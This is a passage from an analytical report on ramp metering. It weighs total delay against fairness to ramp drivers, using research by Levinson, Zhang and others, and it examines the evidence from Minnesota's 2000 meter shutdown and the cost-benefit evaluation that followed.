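| Gini coefficient, individual drivers | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Gini coefficient, average for mainline against average for ramp | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Metering more than halves total and average delay, but it triples the longest delay and moves all the waiting to a much smaller group. About 4,400 mainline drivers save 3.6 minutes each on average and 650 ramp drivers lose 11.5, so metering would win a vote between them by nearly seven to one. The remaining 1,750 drivers notice no difference.

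The two Gini coefficients differ because one compares individual drivers and the other compares the two approaches. Inequality among drivers rises steeply, since fewer than a tenth of them now bear all the delay. Inequality between the approaches does not change, because one approach has all the delay both before and after metering. The second calculation does not account for the mainline having several times as many drivers as the ramp. An analyst could choose whichever grouping helped to defend or attack the meter.

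An operator can also account for fairness by giving ramp delay extra weight. If a minute on the ramp counts w times as much as a minute in the mainline queue, the weighted delay is 125 × w vehicle-hours with metering and 267 without it. The two are equal when w is about 2.1. Above that, the operator should switch the meter off, even though doing so adds 142 vehicle-hours of unweighted delay.

### Winners, losers and the equity impact statement

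Judging a project by its number of winners can also mean rejecting one that saves time overall. David Levinson, a transport engineer at the University of Minnesota, gives the example of ten places joined by roads and one bridge, with 90 possible trips between them. Widening the bridge speeds up the 42 trips that cross it. If the faster bridge attracts more traffic, the extra drivers crowd the roads on either side and slow the other 48 trips. Most trips are then slower, though total travel time may still fall.

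Levinson applied measures of this kind to Trunk Highway 169. He compared 21 March 2000, when the meters were on, with 7 November, when the state had switched them off. The average trip across 105 combinations of entrance and exit took 330 seconds with the meters on and 610 seconds with them off. The Gini coefficient of delay was lower with the meters off, which means that delay was spread more equally.

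The comparison is weak evidence about spatial equity. It uses one day of each kind, and it counts rare trips as much as popular ones because Levinson had no figures for how many people made each trip. Also, the coefficients he plotted measure temporal equity, meaning how much the delay on a given trip varied with departure time.

He proposed that cost-benefit analyses of transport projects include an "equity impact statement", a grid whose rows divide the population in ten ways, including by area, income, race, age and means of travel. One column records whether each group had a fair chance to take part in the decision. The others cover outcomes, such as travel time, money, health and the environment. For a metering plan, one cell would show whether the suburbs with the longest ramp queues had a say in it, and another would show how much time their residents gained or lost.

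Such a grid is useful when people are choosing an objective and may not know whom it will hurt. A controller could not use the grid as its objective, because the cells do not add up to a score. The grid has so many rows because Levinson doubted that there was a single right way to group people.

### Why the most efficient rule is the least equitable

The most efficient rule that Zhang and Levinson found is also the least equitable because it concentrates the waiting at the ramps nearest the bottleneck. In their two-ramp example, the efficient plan holds back 500 of the 1,000 cars an hour at the ramp nearest the bottleneck and none at the other. An equal plan would hold back about 263 an hour at each ramp. The queues would then grow by 526 cars an hour in total instead of 500, which would increase total waiting by about 5 per cent. After an hour at these rates, the longest wait for a driver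 joining a queue would be an hour under the efficient plan and 21 minutes under the equal one.

In this example, equality reduces efficiency, but only slightly. *Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Control and Capacity Allocation Mechanisms* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result from a model of a morning rush hour in which demand responds to cost. The paper defines two measures of fairness, one based on demand and the other on space. In simulations with Chinese survey data, a scheme that was perfectly fair by the demand-based measure came very close to the highest possible economic welfare.

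In the simulation of Trunk Highway 169, Minnesota's rule took 172 vehicle-hours more than the efficient one, but the results don't show how much of that difference was due to fairness. Zhang and Levinson offer two explanations for the difference. Minnesota's rule metered more ramps to relieve each bottleneck, which spreads the waiting. It also checked only a fixed list of known bottlenecks, which has nothing to do with fairness. Zhang and Levinson did not report how evenly either rule spread the ramp delay.

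Operators have often spread the burden of metering across ramps without making equity a formal objective. In Denver, when one ramp reaches its most restrictive rate, a "helper" rule tightens the meter at the next ramp upstream. Such coordination can also introduce unfairness. Li and colleagues examined HERO, a method used in Melbourne and Paris that builds up queues on upstream ramps in proportion to the room available. On their simulated stretch of motorway in Auckland, the longest ramp is 526 metres and the shortest 114, so HERO's target queue is more than four times as long on the longest ramp as on the shortest. At equal release rates, drivers on the longest ramp would wait more than four times as long only because their ramp has more room for a queue.

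Li and colleagues changed the rule to aim for similar queue lengths and reported much better equity with little loss of efficiency. But equal queues still produce unequal waits if the ramps release cars at different rates.

### Giving long waits more weight

*Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters* (Zhang and Levinson, 2005) proposes changing the objective from minimising total travel time to minimising total weighted travel time. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to minimising ramp delay with a varying weight.

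A constant weight on ramp delay would not spread the waiting between ramps. Whatever the weight, one 20-minute wait adds less to the objective than two 11-minute waits, which total 22 minutes. The ranking can reverse if the weight grows with the wait. Suppose each minute counts as 1 plus a tenth of the driver's total wait in minutes. A 20-minute wait then adds 20 × 3, or 60, while two 11-minute waits add 2 × 11 × 2.1, or about 46, so sharing the wait gives the lower total.

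Some evidence suggests that drivers feel this way. In *Illusion of Motion* (Zhang, Xie and Levinson, 2007), 69 people in the Minneapolis-Saint Paul area ranked 16 imaginary trips with different amounts of ramp waiting and motorway driving. They tolerated ramp waits of less than five minutes fairly well. Each further minute bothered them more than the one before, and they found long waits up to twelve times as onerous as time spent moving. Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators should probably minimise drivers' perceived travel time.

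Weights of this kind could make metering score worse than no metering in the worked example. Of the 125 vehicle-hours of ramp delay, about 49 fall within drivers' first five minutes of waiting and 76 come later. If the first five minutes count the same as time in the mainline queue, no metering scores better once later minutes count more than about 2.9 times as much. The figure of twelve is well above this threshold, but it compares waiting with driving in moving traffic, and drivers in the mainline queue are stuck in a jam.

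*Weighting waiting* (Levinson, Harder and colleagues, 2004) made the more relevant comparison, between ramp delay and motorway delay. In a computer survey, people treated ramp delay as 1.6 to 1.7 times as onerous as motorway delay. When people experienced the trips in a driving simulator, they found motorway delay worse. Neither result reaches the threshold of 2.1. At 1.7, the weighted delay with metering is about 213 vehicle-hours, still below 267, and under the simulator result metering's advantage is larger than it was without weights.

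### Who chooses the weights

The disagreement between survey and simulator is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the weights from drivers' preferences. Levinson and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people answering the survey knew what the public thought of ramp meters. If so, the survey's weights partly measure the strength of an existing complaint. Another possible explanation is that a written description does not convey how tiring stop-and-go driving is. Levinson and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

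Even with reliable data on how drivers perceive delays, an operator would still have to decide whether to count the difference in annoyance between 12 minutes waiting on a ramp and 12 minutes lost in a jam. Both make a driver 12 minutes late, so an operator might reasonably ignore the difference, or might treat it as a real harm. The twelve-fold weight also comes from people judging their own trips, so it does not show that they would accept longer journeys for thousands of people to spare a few strangers a long wait.

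Li and colleagues report that Zhang and Levinson themselves acknowledged the difficulty of finding an effective weighting function. I think the difficulty is real but is not a reason to go back to total delay, which also weights minutes. It gives every minute a weight of 1, including the twentieth minute at a red light. Explicit weights have the advantage that people can see and argue about them.

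### An equity rule that also cut delay

The case for a trade-off weakens if a fairer rule can be faster too. C-EQ-ALINEA, which Riehl and colleagues published in January 2026, adds one term to the ALINEA formula:

new rate = ALINEA's new rate + coordination gain × (average rate at neighbouring ramps − own rate)

The average covers up to three ramps on either side, with nearer ramps counting more. If a ramp releases 400 cars an hour, its neighbours average 700 and the coordination gain is 0.1, the extra term adds 30 cars an hour to its rate. The formula makes release rates more alike, but it doesn't include delays or queues, so any effect on the fairness of waits is indirect.

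Riehl and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of Amsterdam's ring road. They calibrated it with Dutch traffic data, ran it ten times for each controller and evaluated the period from 10 in the morning to 6 in the evening. They judged fairness by four notions, each with its own measure:

- Harsanyian fairness, after the economist John Harsanyi, is the average delay across ramps.
- Egalitarian fairness is the Gini coefficient of the ramps' average delays.
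- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, concerns whoever is worst off, here the ramp with the highest average delay.
- Aristotelian fairness concerns outcomes in proportion to contributions. The measure is the average delay with busier ramps counting for more.

The first and last measures are both averages, so a controller can improve them just by reducing delay. Only the Gini coefficient measures evenness directly. The Rawlsian measure is calculated for the worst ramp, not the worst-treated driver.

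The table gives results for no control, ALINEA, an older coordinated method called METALINE, and two versions of the new rule. Version A has the lowest total delay of the six versions tested. Version B uses fewer neighbours and calculates their weights differently.

| | No control | ALINEA | METALINE | C-EQ-ALINEA, version A | C-EQ-ALINEA, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyian: average delay (seconds) | 283 | 179 | 186 | 125 | 157 |
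| Egalitarian: Gini coefficient | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.189 | 0.194 |
| Rawlsian: worst ramp (seconds) | 550 | 330 | 325 | 259 | 266 |
| Aristotelian: weighted average (seconds) | 289 | 174 | 170 | 118 | 166 |
| Total delay (vehicle-hours) | 3,591 | 2,230 | 2,079 | 1,479 | 1,931 |
| Vehicles that entered | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,555 | 40,798 | 43,795 |

Version A improves on no control by every measure of delay and fairness. Of the 11 ramps in the fairness comparison, ten have lower average delays, and the other's average delay rises by less than half a second. The result depends on the settings. One of the six versions has a Gini coefficient of 0.289, which is higher than with no control, and more total delay than plain ALINEA.

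### The vehicles that did not enter

With version A, about 4,200 fewer vehicles (9 per cent) entered the network than with no control. Riehl and colleagues describe throughput as robustly preserved. They do not state what happened to the missing vehicles or whether total delay includes any time those vehicles spent waiting to enter. Dividing total delay by the number of vehicles that entered gives 130 seconds, close to the reported average of 126. The average evidently covers only vehicles that entered, which suggests, but does not prove, that the total does too.

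Version A saves 2,112 vehicle-hours compared with no control, or 30 minutes for each missing vehicle. If those vehicles were a backlog that built up steadily over the last hour of the evaluation, they would have waited about 30 minutes each on average, which would cancel the saving. An average wait of only 11 minutes would cancel the advantage over ALINEA.

Other comparisons in the table are more reliable. Version B let in 240 more vehicles than METALINE and still had less total delay, a lower Gini coefficient and less delay at the worst ramp. Plain ALINEA saved 1,361 vehicle-hours compared with no control and let in only 182 fewer vehicles, so those vehicles would have to wait more than seven hours each, on average, to cancel the saving. It also improved all four measures of fairness. The simulation is therefore good evidence that metering can make a motorway both faster and fairer, but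 not that the improvement is as large as version A's results suggest.

This is compatible with Zhang and Levinson's argument, which concerns the most efficient plan. No plan is faster than that one, so any fairer plan must be slower. ALINEA and METALINE are not the most efficient plans possible, so another plan could be both faster and fairer than they are.

How a meter affects ramp drivers also depends on how much delay they face without one. In the worked example, they merge without delay when there is no meter, so they can only lose from having one. In the Amsterdam simulation, drivers from every ramp also sit in the mainline jam when there is no control. Those from the worst ramp lose more than nine minutes each, so they have the most to gain from clearing the jam. A driver's gain depends on how far he travels along the cleared road, which fits Levinson and Zhang's finding that metering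 on Trunk Highway 169 hurt trips of three exits or fewer.

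## The Minnesota dispute and the shutdown of 2000

In the autumn of 2000, Minnesota switched off every ramp meter in the Minneapolis-Saint Paul area for nearly eight weeks. The state legislature had ordered the shutdown to find out how the meters affected traffic and safety. The shutdown produced unusually good data but did not settle the argument, because the assessment of the meters depended on the objective used to judge them.

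### How the system grew

Cambridge Systematics dates the first Twin Cities test of ramp meters to 1969. According to MnDOT's history, the department installed the first permanent meters in October 1970, on the southbound lanes of Interstates 35E and 35W, and opened a traffic control centre in 1972. A larger project on I-35W later added cameras, speed sensors, electronic signs and bypass lanes that let vehicles with several occupants skip the ramp queue (Streets.mn, 2019). By 2000, about 430 meters controlled access to some 210 miles of motorway.

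Most of the growth came in the 1990s. David Levinson, the Minnesota transport engineer who proposed the equity impact statement, describes this period in Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring*. New roads had become expensive and unpopular, and MnDOT's leaders saw meters as a cheap way to get a little more capacity and a lot more speed out of existing roads. But traffic kept growing, and by the late 1990s drivers at some ramps were waiting 20 minutes or more.

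Levinson is the main source on the dispute, but he also took part in it. MnDOT commissioned three University of Minnesota studies, hoping to avoid a shutdown, and Levinson and Zhang list the department as the funder of their own work on the subject. By Levinson's account, the university researchers were then excluded from the official evaluation because of that funding. The description of what the engineers believed depends mostly on his word, though the legislative record and the newspaper quotations do not.

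### The control rule before 2000

The rule that ran the meters was called ZONE. Feng, Hourdos and Michalopoulos (2006), in *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy*, identify it as the predecessor of a strategy that Minnesota introduced in late 2002. ZONE divided each motorway into stretches a few miles long, each ending at a bottleneck. For each stretch, it balanced the traffic coming in against the traffic that could get out:

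flow allowed from metered ramps = bottleneck capacity + flow leaving at exits + spare room on the mainline − flow arriving on the mainline − flow from unmetered ramps

Suppose the bottleneck can carry 4,400 vehicles an hour and 900 leave at exits before it. If 4,000 arrive on the mainline, 300 come from unmetered ramps and the mainline has no spare room, the metered ramps can release a total of 1,000 an hour. If 1,500 drivers an hour want to join, the ramp queues grow by 500 an hour. Streets.mn describes the same approach as calculating what the bottleneck can carry, holding the excess on the ramps and pushing short trips on to local streets.

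The balance, like ALINEA, has no term for the cars waiting on the ramp. It also depends on an estimate of capacity, which ALINEA does not need, and capacity varies with weather and other conditions. *A Dynamic-Zone-Based Coordinated Ramp-Metering Algorithm With Queue Constraints for Minnesota's Freeways* gives this variation as the reason for a later redesign based on density, because the density at which a road reaches capacity is steadier than the capacity itself. When the estimate is too low, the meters hold drivers back from a road that has room for them. This may be partly why drivers complained about red lights beside free-flowing traffic.

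### The engineers' defence

According to Levinson, MnDOT's engineers were certain that metering was right and thought a shutdown would be "catastrophic". They did not regard ramp delay as an important measure. They reasoned that if the motorway carried more vehicles at higher speeds, fewer vehicles were using slower streets, so total delay had to be lower. They were not troubled that some drivers had long commutes so that others could have shorter ones.

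In November 1999 the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* quoted the department's chief ramp-meter engineer, who would "encourage" drivers with no faster route "to change jobs or change houses". The engineer also thought that the suburb of Edina should build some arterials (main roads other than motorways).

The remarks were tactless, but the reasoning behind them was respectable. It resembles Papageorgiou and colleagues' argument for throughput, which holds only if demand is fixed and the count covers the whole network, including the ramps. Checking whether those conditions held in the Twin Cities required measurement, and Levinson says the engineers strongly resisted outside analysis.

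### From complaints to an order

In 1997 a bill in the Minnesota Legislature proposed a university study of the meters, covering safety, effects on other commuter routes and alternatives to metering. Two years later a Senate bill, *SF 14* (Minnesota Legislature, 1999), would have set every meter to flashing yellow for all of October. Williams (1999) summarises a matching House bill in *Study of highway ramp meters*. Minnesota Public Radio's *Ramp meters...what happens if we turn them off* (1999) introduced the idea to listeners by describing meters as devices that "control the lives of legions of motorists".

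SF 14 called only for a report on "the traffic flow results on expressways and freeways" and did not mention waits on ramps. A study that followed its wording would have measured freeway traffic, where meters do best, and left out the ramp waits that annoyed drivers. The bill's sponsors therefore came close to adopting the same measure the engineers used.

The leading campaigner was Dick Day, a state senator from Owatonna, a rural town outside the metered area. NewsNight Minnesota's *Dick Day* (2000) introduces him as the originator of the shutdown and the Senate's minority leader. His "Freedom to Drive" package would have switched off all the meters, opened car-pool lanes to everyone and reserved the left lane for passing. According to the Minnesota Daily's *Improving traffic*, he thought the real problem was that the state had built too few roads, and he preferred to deal with that directly.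 Day claimed to drive 70,000 miles a year, and Levinson leaves readers to judge that figure. A driver coming in from Owatonna would have joined the motorway well before the first meter, so the meters probably made Day's trips faster.

In May 2000, the Minnesota Legislature ordered MnDOT to shut down the ramp meters, study the effects on traffic flow and safety, and report before the next session. The order was a small part of a large spending act, *Laws of Minnesota for 2000, Chapter 479* (2000). Williams (2000), in *Omnibus Transportation Appropriations Bill*, puts the act's highway money at $538 million, some of it for relieving bottlenecks in the Twin Cities.

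### Who ran the evaluation

MnDOT hired a team of consultants led by Cambridge Systematics for a $651,600 study and set up two committees to oversee it. David Jennings, president of the Greater Minneapolis Chamber of Commerce, chaired the Advisory Committee, which had seats for four state legislators, the State Patrol, the American Automobile Association, a warehouse company, transit agencies, local governments and MnDOT itself. James Grube, who ran Hennepin County's transportation department, chaired the Technical Committee, made up of city, county, state and federal agencies. Three outside traffic experts reviewed the work.

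The arrangement was reasonably but not fully independent. MnDOT paid for the study, supplied its project manager and sat on both committees. But the committees helped choose the consultants and the measures, and Levinson says many of MnDOT's ramp-meter engineers had no part in the study. The automobile association was the only drivers' organisation on either committee, and no member specifically represented the neighbourhoods with the longest ramp queues.

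The legislature had asked about traffic flow and safety. The committees and consultants chose to measure ramp waits, the predictability of travel times, effects on buses, and public opinion as well.

### How the study worked

The evaluators collected data for five weeks with the meters on, from 11 September to 15 October. MnDOT announced the shutdown on 9 October, a week ahead, which gave drivers time to plan but little time to change their habits before it began. On 16 October all the meters switched to flashing yellow. Minnesota Public Radio's *First day of ramp meter turn-off isn't a disaster* (2000) reported an uneventful rush hour. The evaluators gave drivers a week to adjust, then collected traffic data until 17 November. The meters stayed off until 8 December while MnDOT reviewed its policy. Cameras, message signs and crews for clearing accidents worked as usual throughout, so the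 comparison isolates the effect of the meters.

Measuring 210 miles of road in detail would have cost too much. The team sorted the region's motorways into four types and chose a corridor to represent each:

- I-494, part of the ring road, with traffic from suburb to suburb
- I-35W south of Minneapolis, where a river crossing limits the alternatives
- I-94 between the two downtowns, busy in both directions
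- I-35E north of Saint Paul, a commuter route into the city

According to Cambridge Systematics, seven cars repeatedly drove the corridors and the parallel roads. Each driver tried to pass as many vehicles as passed him, which keeps a test car near the median speed of the traffic. Road detectors counted vehicles on the motorway, rubber tubes counted them on nearby streets, and at least two observers at each ramp recorded when cars joined and left the queue.

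Interviewers also made about 1,500 telephone calls to travellers, half before the shutdown and half during it. They reached a third of the people by random dialling across the region. The rest were users of the four corridors, whom the team found by recording 58,000 number plates and matching them to telephone numbers.

### What happened without the meters

Average speed on the test corridors fell from 53.5 miles an hour to 46.1, or 14 per cent. Travel time over a corridor, which averaged about nine miles, rose by 22 per cent, or about 2.5 minutes. Traffic volume fell by 9 per cent. Vehicle-miles travelled, which the evaluators used as their measure of throughput, fell by 14 per cent at the busiest times. On the ramps, waits that had averaged 2.3 minutes practically disappeared. (A summary on the department's website, MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, gives the fall in speed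 as 7 per cent, apparently a slip for 7 miles an hour.)

Crashes needed a correction for the season, because Minnesota's roads get darker and more slippery between September and November. On metered motorways at peak times, crashes rose from 261 in the weeks with meters to 476 in the weeks without. Over the same weeks of 1998 and 1999, when the meters stayed on, they had risen from 236 to 341 on average, or 44.5 per cent. An ordinary autumn would therefore have taken the 261 to about 377:

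476 ÷ 377 = 1.26

The study found 26 per cent more crashes without meters (476) than with them (377). The Federal Highway Administration reports the same result as 21 per cent fewer crashes with meters, because it measures the change from 476.

The correction is based on fairly small numbers. If crashes happen independently, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 4 to 53 per cent around the estimate, and a stormy week would widen that range. The types of crash that increased make a real effect more believable. After the seasonal correction, side-swipes tripled and rear-end collisions rose by 15 per cent, and bunches of merging cars tend to cause both.

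So the engineers were right about the direction of the effects on the motorway and wrong about a catastrophe. Their reasoning about total delay did less well. Cambridge Systematics works out the balance for an average corridor in one peak period:

- 14,442 vehicles on the mainline × 2.45 minutes = 590 hours saved by metering
- 13,424 vehicles on the ramps × 2.31 minutes = 516 hours lost

The net saving is 74 hours, an eighth of the saving on the mainline alone. The table applies the same calculation to each corridor. The calculation is rough because it assumes that every vehicle on the mainline drives the whole corridor.

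| Corridor and peak | Change in volume with meters off | Mainline hours saved by metering | Ramp hours lost to metering | Net hours saved by metering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 0% | 256 | 424 | −168 |
| I-494 southbound, morning | −9% | 897 | 357 | 540 |
| I-35W northbound, morning | −9% | 144 | 387 | −243 |
| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | −5% | 796 | 488 | 308 |
| I-94 westbound, morning | −5% | 791 | 470 | 321 |
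| I-94 westbound, afternoon | −7% | 895 | 1,236 | −341 |
| I-35E northbound, afternoon | −19% | 112 | 157 | −45 |
| I-35E southbound, morning | −17% | 876 | 277 | 599 |

Metering reduced mainline travel time in all eight cases. With ramp waits included, it reduced total travel time in four and increased it in four. An operator who cared about throughput would have most wanted to keep the meters on I-35E in the afternoon, where volume fell most during the shutdown, even though the meters there added slightly more time to drivers' trips than they saved.

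The engineers' argument failed on I-94 westbound in the afternoon, where metering raised both flow and speed but added more delay in the ramp queues than it saved on the mainline. This was probably because demand was not fixed. Without meters, some drivers left the motorway or travelled at another time, so those who remained met less congestion than if everyone had stayed. The figures do not include whatever the drivers who changed their plans lost by doing so.

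### Forty million dollars

The evaluators extended the corridor results to the whole metered system and assigned a dollar value to each effect. They valued everyone's time at $9.85 an hour, whether spent on a ramp or on the motorway. The table shows the yearly benefits of metering in 2000 dollars.

| Effect of metering | Change per year | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 25,121 hours saved | 0.25 |
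| Reliability of travel time | 2.58 million hours of unexpected delay avoided | 25.4 |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | 18.2 |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | 4.1 |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −8.0 |
| **Total** | | **40.0** |

Metering cost about $2.6 million a year, so the ratio of benefits to costs was 15 to 1. Even counting the full $7.9 million cost of the region's traffic management system, the ratio was 5 to 1. On this evidence, Cambridge Systematics called ramp metering a cost-effective use of public money.

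Travel time, the benefit most people would expect from a traffic signal on a motorway, contributes less than 1 per cent of the total. According to the appendix, MnDOT's *Summary of Benefit Cost/Calculations*, metering saved 7.55 million hours a year on the mainline, worth $74.3 million, but added 7.52 million hours on the ramps, worth $74.1 million, leaving a net saving of $0.25 million.

Metering cost $2.6 million a year, and an operator could correctly calculate very different benefits depending on which travel time they counted. The benefit would have been $74.3 million, or 28 times the cost, if they counted only mainline travel time, but about $250,000 if they counted all travel time and nothing else.

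The saving is also too small to trust, because it would become a loss if ramp delay were just 1 per cent higher than estimated. Extending the estimates to the whole region also affects the result. By the rough calculation above, mainline savings exceeded ramp losses by about a quarter on the test corridors, but by only a third of 1 per cent across the region. Metering moved roughly seven and a half million hours of delay a year from the motorway to the ramps, and the safest reading is that it had no clear effect on total travel time.

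### Dollar values that decide the total

The case for the old system therefore depends on reliability and crashes, and on the assumption that an hour on a ramp is no worse than an hour on the motorway. The computer survey by Levinson, Harder and colleagues gave an upper figure of 1.7 times the standard value for ramp delay. Using that figure adds $51.9 million to the cost of the ramp waits and turns the total benefit of $40.0 million into a loss of $11.8 million. The benefit falls to zero at a weight of about 1.54. Their driving simulator gave the opposite result, which would make metering look better than it does in the official table, so the choice of experiment can determine whether the evaluation shows a net benefit or a loss.

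Reliability is the largest item and the least familiar. The evaluators measured it by the standard deviation of travel time, which shows how far trips typically differ from the average. Without meters, the standard deviation rose from 2.1 minutes to 4.0 on the motorway, an increase of 91 per cent, and fell from 1.9 minutes almost to zero on the ramps. The evaluators gave a minute of standard deviation the same value as a minute of ordinary delay. Cambridge Systematics considers this cautious and notes in its summary that other research suggests a value up to three times as high. Tripling the value would raise the total to about $91 million, and leaving reliability out would cut the total to $14.6 million.

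Drivers probably expected some of the variation, since the test cars ran throughout the rush hour and commuters know that traffic is slower in the middle of it than at the start or end. Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, studied several Twin Cities motorways in the afternoon peak and estimated the benefit from reliability at about 37 per cent of the benefit from shorter average travel times. In the official table, the reliability benefit is about 100 times the travel-time benefit. Most of that difference arises because the official travel-time saving is close to zero, but even on the mainline alone the evaluators valued reliability slightly above travel time, at $80.5 million against $74.3 million.

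Another flaw in the reliability figure works against metering. The evaluators subtracted the worsening on the ramps from the improvement on the mainline, but standard deviations don't add up like minutes. If the two delays vary independently, a driver who meets both has a combined standard deviation of

√(2.07² + 1.9²) = 2.8 minutes

with metering and 4.0 without, an improvement of 1.2 minutes. Simple subtraction gives almost no improvement for the same driver. For people who waited at a meter, then, the study may have undervalued the gain in reliability.

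Nearly three-quarters of the crash benefit comes from kinds of crash for which the shutdown gave little or no evidence. No fatal crashes occurred in either study period. Injury crashes rose by only about 3 per cent more than the season would explain, and Cambridge Systematics warns that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Yet the benefit table lists 5.6 fatal crashes a year, worth $6.6 million, and 334 injury crashes, worth $6.8 million, as prevented by metering. The well-supported part of the benefit is the $4.8 million for damage to vehicles.

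The fuel estimate errs in the other direction, against metering. The evaluators assumed that vehicles moved at steady speeds and burned more fuel when they went faster, and they ignored the fuel wasted in stop-and-go traffic. Studies in four other places found that metering saved between 6 and 13 per cent of fuel. The $8.0 million fuel cost attributed to metering is therefore probably too high, and metering may even have saved fuel.

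Metering was probably worth its running costs. Even without counting any gains in reliability or reductions in fatal crashes, the benefits come to about $8 million a year, three times the cost of the meters. But this conclusion depends on treating time on the ramp and time on the motorway as equal, which drivers disputed.

### Short trips and long trips

A driver waits at the ramp once but saves time with each mile driven afterward. On the average test corridor, metering saved about 16 seconds a mile, so a driver had to go roughly eight and a half miles to make up for an average wait. The distance was about five miles on southbound I-494 in the morning and about 26 miles on I-35W, because ramp waits there were long and metering saved little time on the mainline. These distances assume that the saving is spread evenly along the road, but they show why two commuters could honestly hold opposite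 views of the same system.

Levinson and Zhang (2006), in *Ramp Meters on Trial*, studied the same shutdown using afternoon-peak detector data from several motorways. They compared seven measures, including mobility, equity, productivity, travel-time predictability and changes in demand. They found that meters helped long trips relative to short ones, which fits their earlier finding that the meters on Trunk Highway 169 hurt trips of three exits or fewer and helped longer ones. They concluded that the state needed a control rule that takes ramp delay into account, not that it should scrap the meters.

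Levinson had an interest in the subject, but the official consultants saw the same pattern. Marc Cutler, who led the evaluation for Cambridge Systematics, told the Associated Press that commutes had become longer for people farthest from downtown and shorter for people closer in (News On 6, *Study May Boost Highway Ramp Meters*, 2000). Only 54 per cent of peak travellers on the test corridors routinely encountered a working meter. The others used bypass lanes, passed meters that were flashing yellow or joined the road beyond the metered area, so they benefited from the faster motorway without waiting.

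### What the study could not see

The shutdown covered one autumn, and all the meters went off together. No metered corridor remained for comparison, so anything else that changed between September and November could have affected the results. The evaluators corrected crashes for the season but not speeds. Their own tests found a statistically significant difference between speeds on wet and dry roads, yet they analysed all the days together. If the later weeks were wetter, the weather caused some of the slowdown that the evaluators attributed to the missing meters. Weather probably does not explain the whole effect, because the 14 per cent fall in speed was large and travel times rose in every case. However, it could easily explain the tiny saving in total travel time.

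The missing 9 per cent of traffic, about 1,275 vehicles in the average corridor in each peak period, is harder to explain. Average volumes on the monitored parallel roads hardly changed, but volumes on some individual roads changed considerably. Afternoon traffic on eastbound Marshall Avenue, beside I-94, rose by 40 per cent, from 1,622 vehicles to 2,265, while westbound morning traffic fell by about the same proportion. Cambridge Systematics suggests that the missing drivers used streets outside the study, travelled at other times or stayed at home. Zhang and Levinson (2002), in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, found evidence that long non-work trips moved out of the peak.

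The evaluators found no clear effect on local streets in either direction and left them out of the dollar total. The total could therefore omit a cost of switching off the meters, if drivers moved to local streets because the motorway had become slow, or a benefit, if some streets became quieter because drivers no longer had to avoid ramp queues. The evaluators also left out heavier congestion on unmetered motorways beyond the ring road, which would have counted in favour of metering.

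Five weeks was also too short to see people change their homes, jobs or means of travel. Bus ridership rose by about 1 per cent, within normal variation, but transit operators feared that it would fall later because buses could no longer gain time over cars by skipping the ramp queues.

Perhaps the most important limitation of the shutdown is that it compared the strict metering of 2000 only with no metering. It could not show how much of the gain in speed and safety would have remained with shorter waits, which most drivers turned out to want.

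### What drivers wanted

Before the shutdown, people on most corridors said they waited five or six minutes at the meter. The measured average over the whole peak period was less than half that. Cambridge Systematics says travellers typically perceive waits as about twice as long as they are, but also notes that the reported times match the measurements for the busiest hour. Many of these drivers may have described their usual trip correctly.

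The interviewers asked corridor users what should happen to the system. The figures are approximate.

| | Before the shutdown | During the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the meters as they were | 20% | 10% |
| Modify the system | 60% | 70% |
| Shut the meters down permanently | 20% | 20% |

Driving without meters did not increase support for Day's position, but it halved the already small support for MnDOT's. With about 500 people in each round, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. People interviewed during the shutdown tended to think that traffic had become worse, and they appreciated the purpose of the meters more. They were also more likely to say that the waits had been too long, that the region had too many meters and that the meters ran when traffic was flowing freely. When asked for improvements, they most often suggested shorter waits, longer green lights when the motorway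 was quiet, shorter hours of operation and fewer meters.

Drivers' opinions of metering followed their experience of the shutdown. Users of I-494, where the morning slowdown was among the worst, thought their trips had become longer, and their support for metering rose the most. Users of I-35W, where drivers had lost more time waiting at the ramps than metering saved, thought their trips had become shorter. The small focus groups are less reliable evidence than the telephone surveys. They met in Bloomington, which the evaluators acknowledge slightly favoured people from the city and inner suburbs, who were more likely to gain from the shutdown.

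Cutler added that people seemed to support fewer meters, even if their own commutes took longer, because they felt more in control of their drive. No item in the benefit table could capture this preference. Even if it is unwise, it isn't based on a misunderstanding about travel times, so better information about time savings would not remove it.

### A new principle

The evaluators recommended that MnDOT keep metering but change its purpose. They said the system should move as much rush-hour traffic as possible, consistent with safety and with "public consensus regarding queue length at meters". They also recommended that MnDOT work with the people affected to define new objectives, constraints and criteria, which might include ramp waits, the room on each ramp and differences in commuting time between places.

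The principle made the ramp queue a matter of policy, which it had not been under ZONE. It left open how long a wait the public would accept and how much speed to give up for a shorter queue. MnDOT had already begun to answer these questions by trial and error. When the meters came back on in December, they ran for fewer hours and changed to green more quickly, and several stayed on flashing yellow. The department later set a maximum wait of four minutes for most ramps.

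The US Department of Transportation reports that in a 2001 follow-up study, after the first compromise, traffic flow and safety had not returned to the levels of full metering, but support for a complete shutdown had fallen from 21 per cent to about 14. Some legislators still wanted to go further. A 2003 bill in the Minnesota Legislature proposed switching off the meters at half of the ramps, using the study's evidence on which were least effective as a starting point. The bill's criteria were traffic flow and safety, so a ramp with a very long wait could have kept its meter.

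## Queue spillback and waiting limits as constraints

An operator can make a ramp meter account for the queue by adding a penalty to its objective, like the weights Zhang and Levinson proposed for long waits, or by setting a limit that holds even when exceeding it would improve traffic elsewhere. After the shutdown, Minnesota chose limits, including the four-minute maximum wait. The choice between a penalty and a limit matters most when a queue spills back onto the street.

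### Who pays when the ramp is full

A diagram in FHWA's primer shows the usual problem, in which the ramp is full and cars bound for the motorway wait in a through lane of the street, blocking drivers who want to go straight on. If the line reaches back across a junction, cross traffic can't get through on a green light. A bus in that traffic is delayed as long as a car, but with perhaps 40 people on board. Stopped cars also block the pedestrian crossing. A city usually owns the street and receives the complaints, but it doesn't run the meter.

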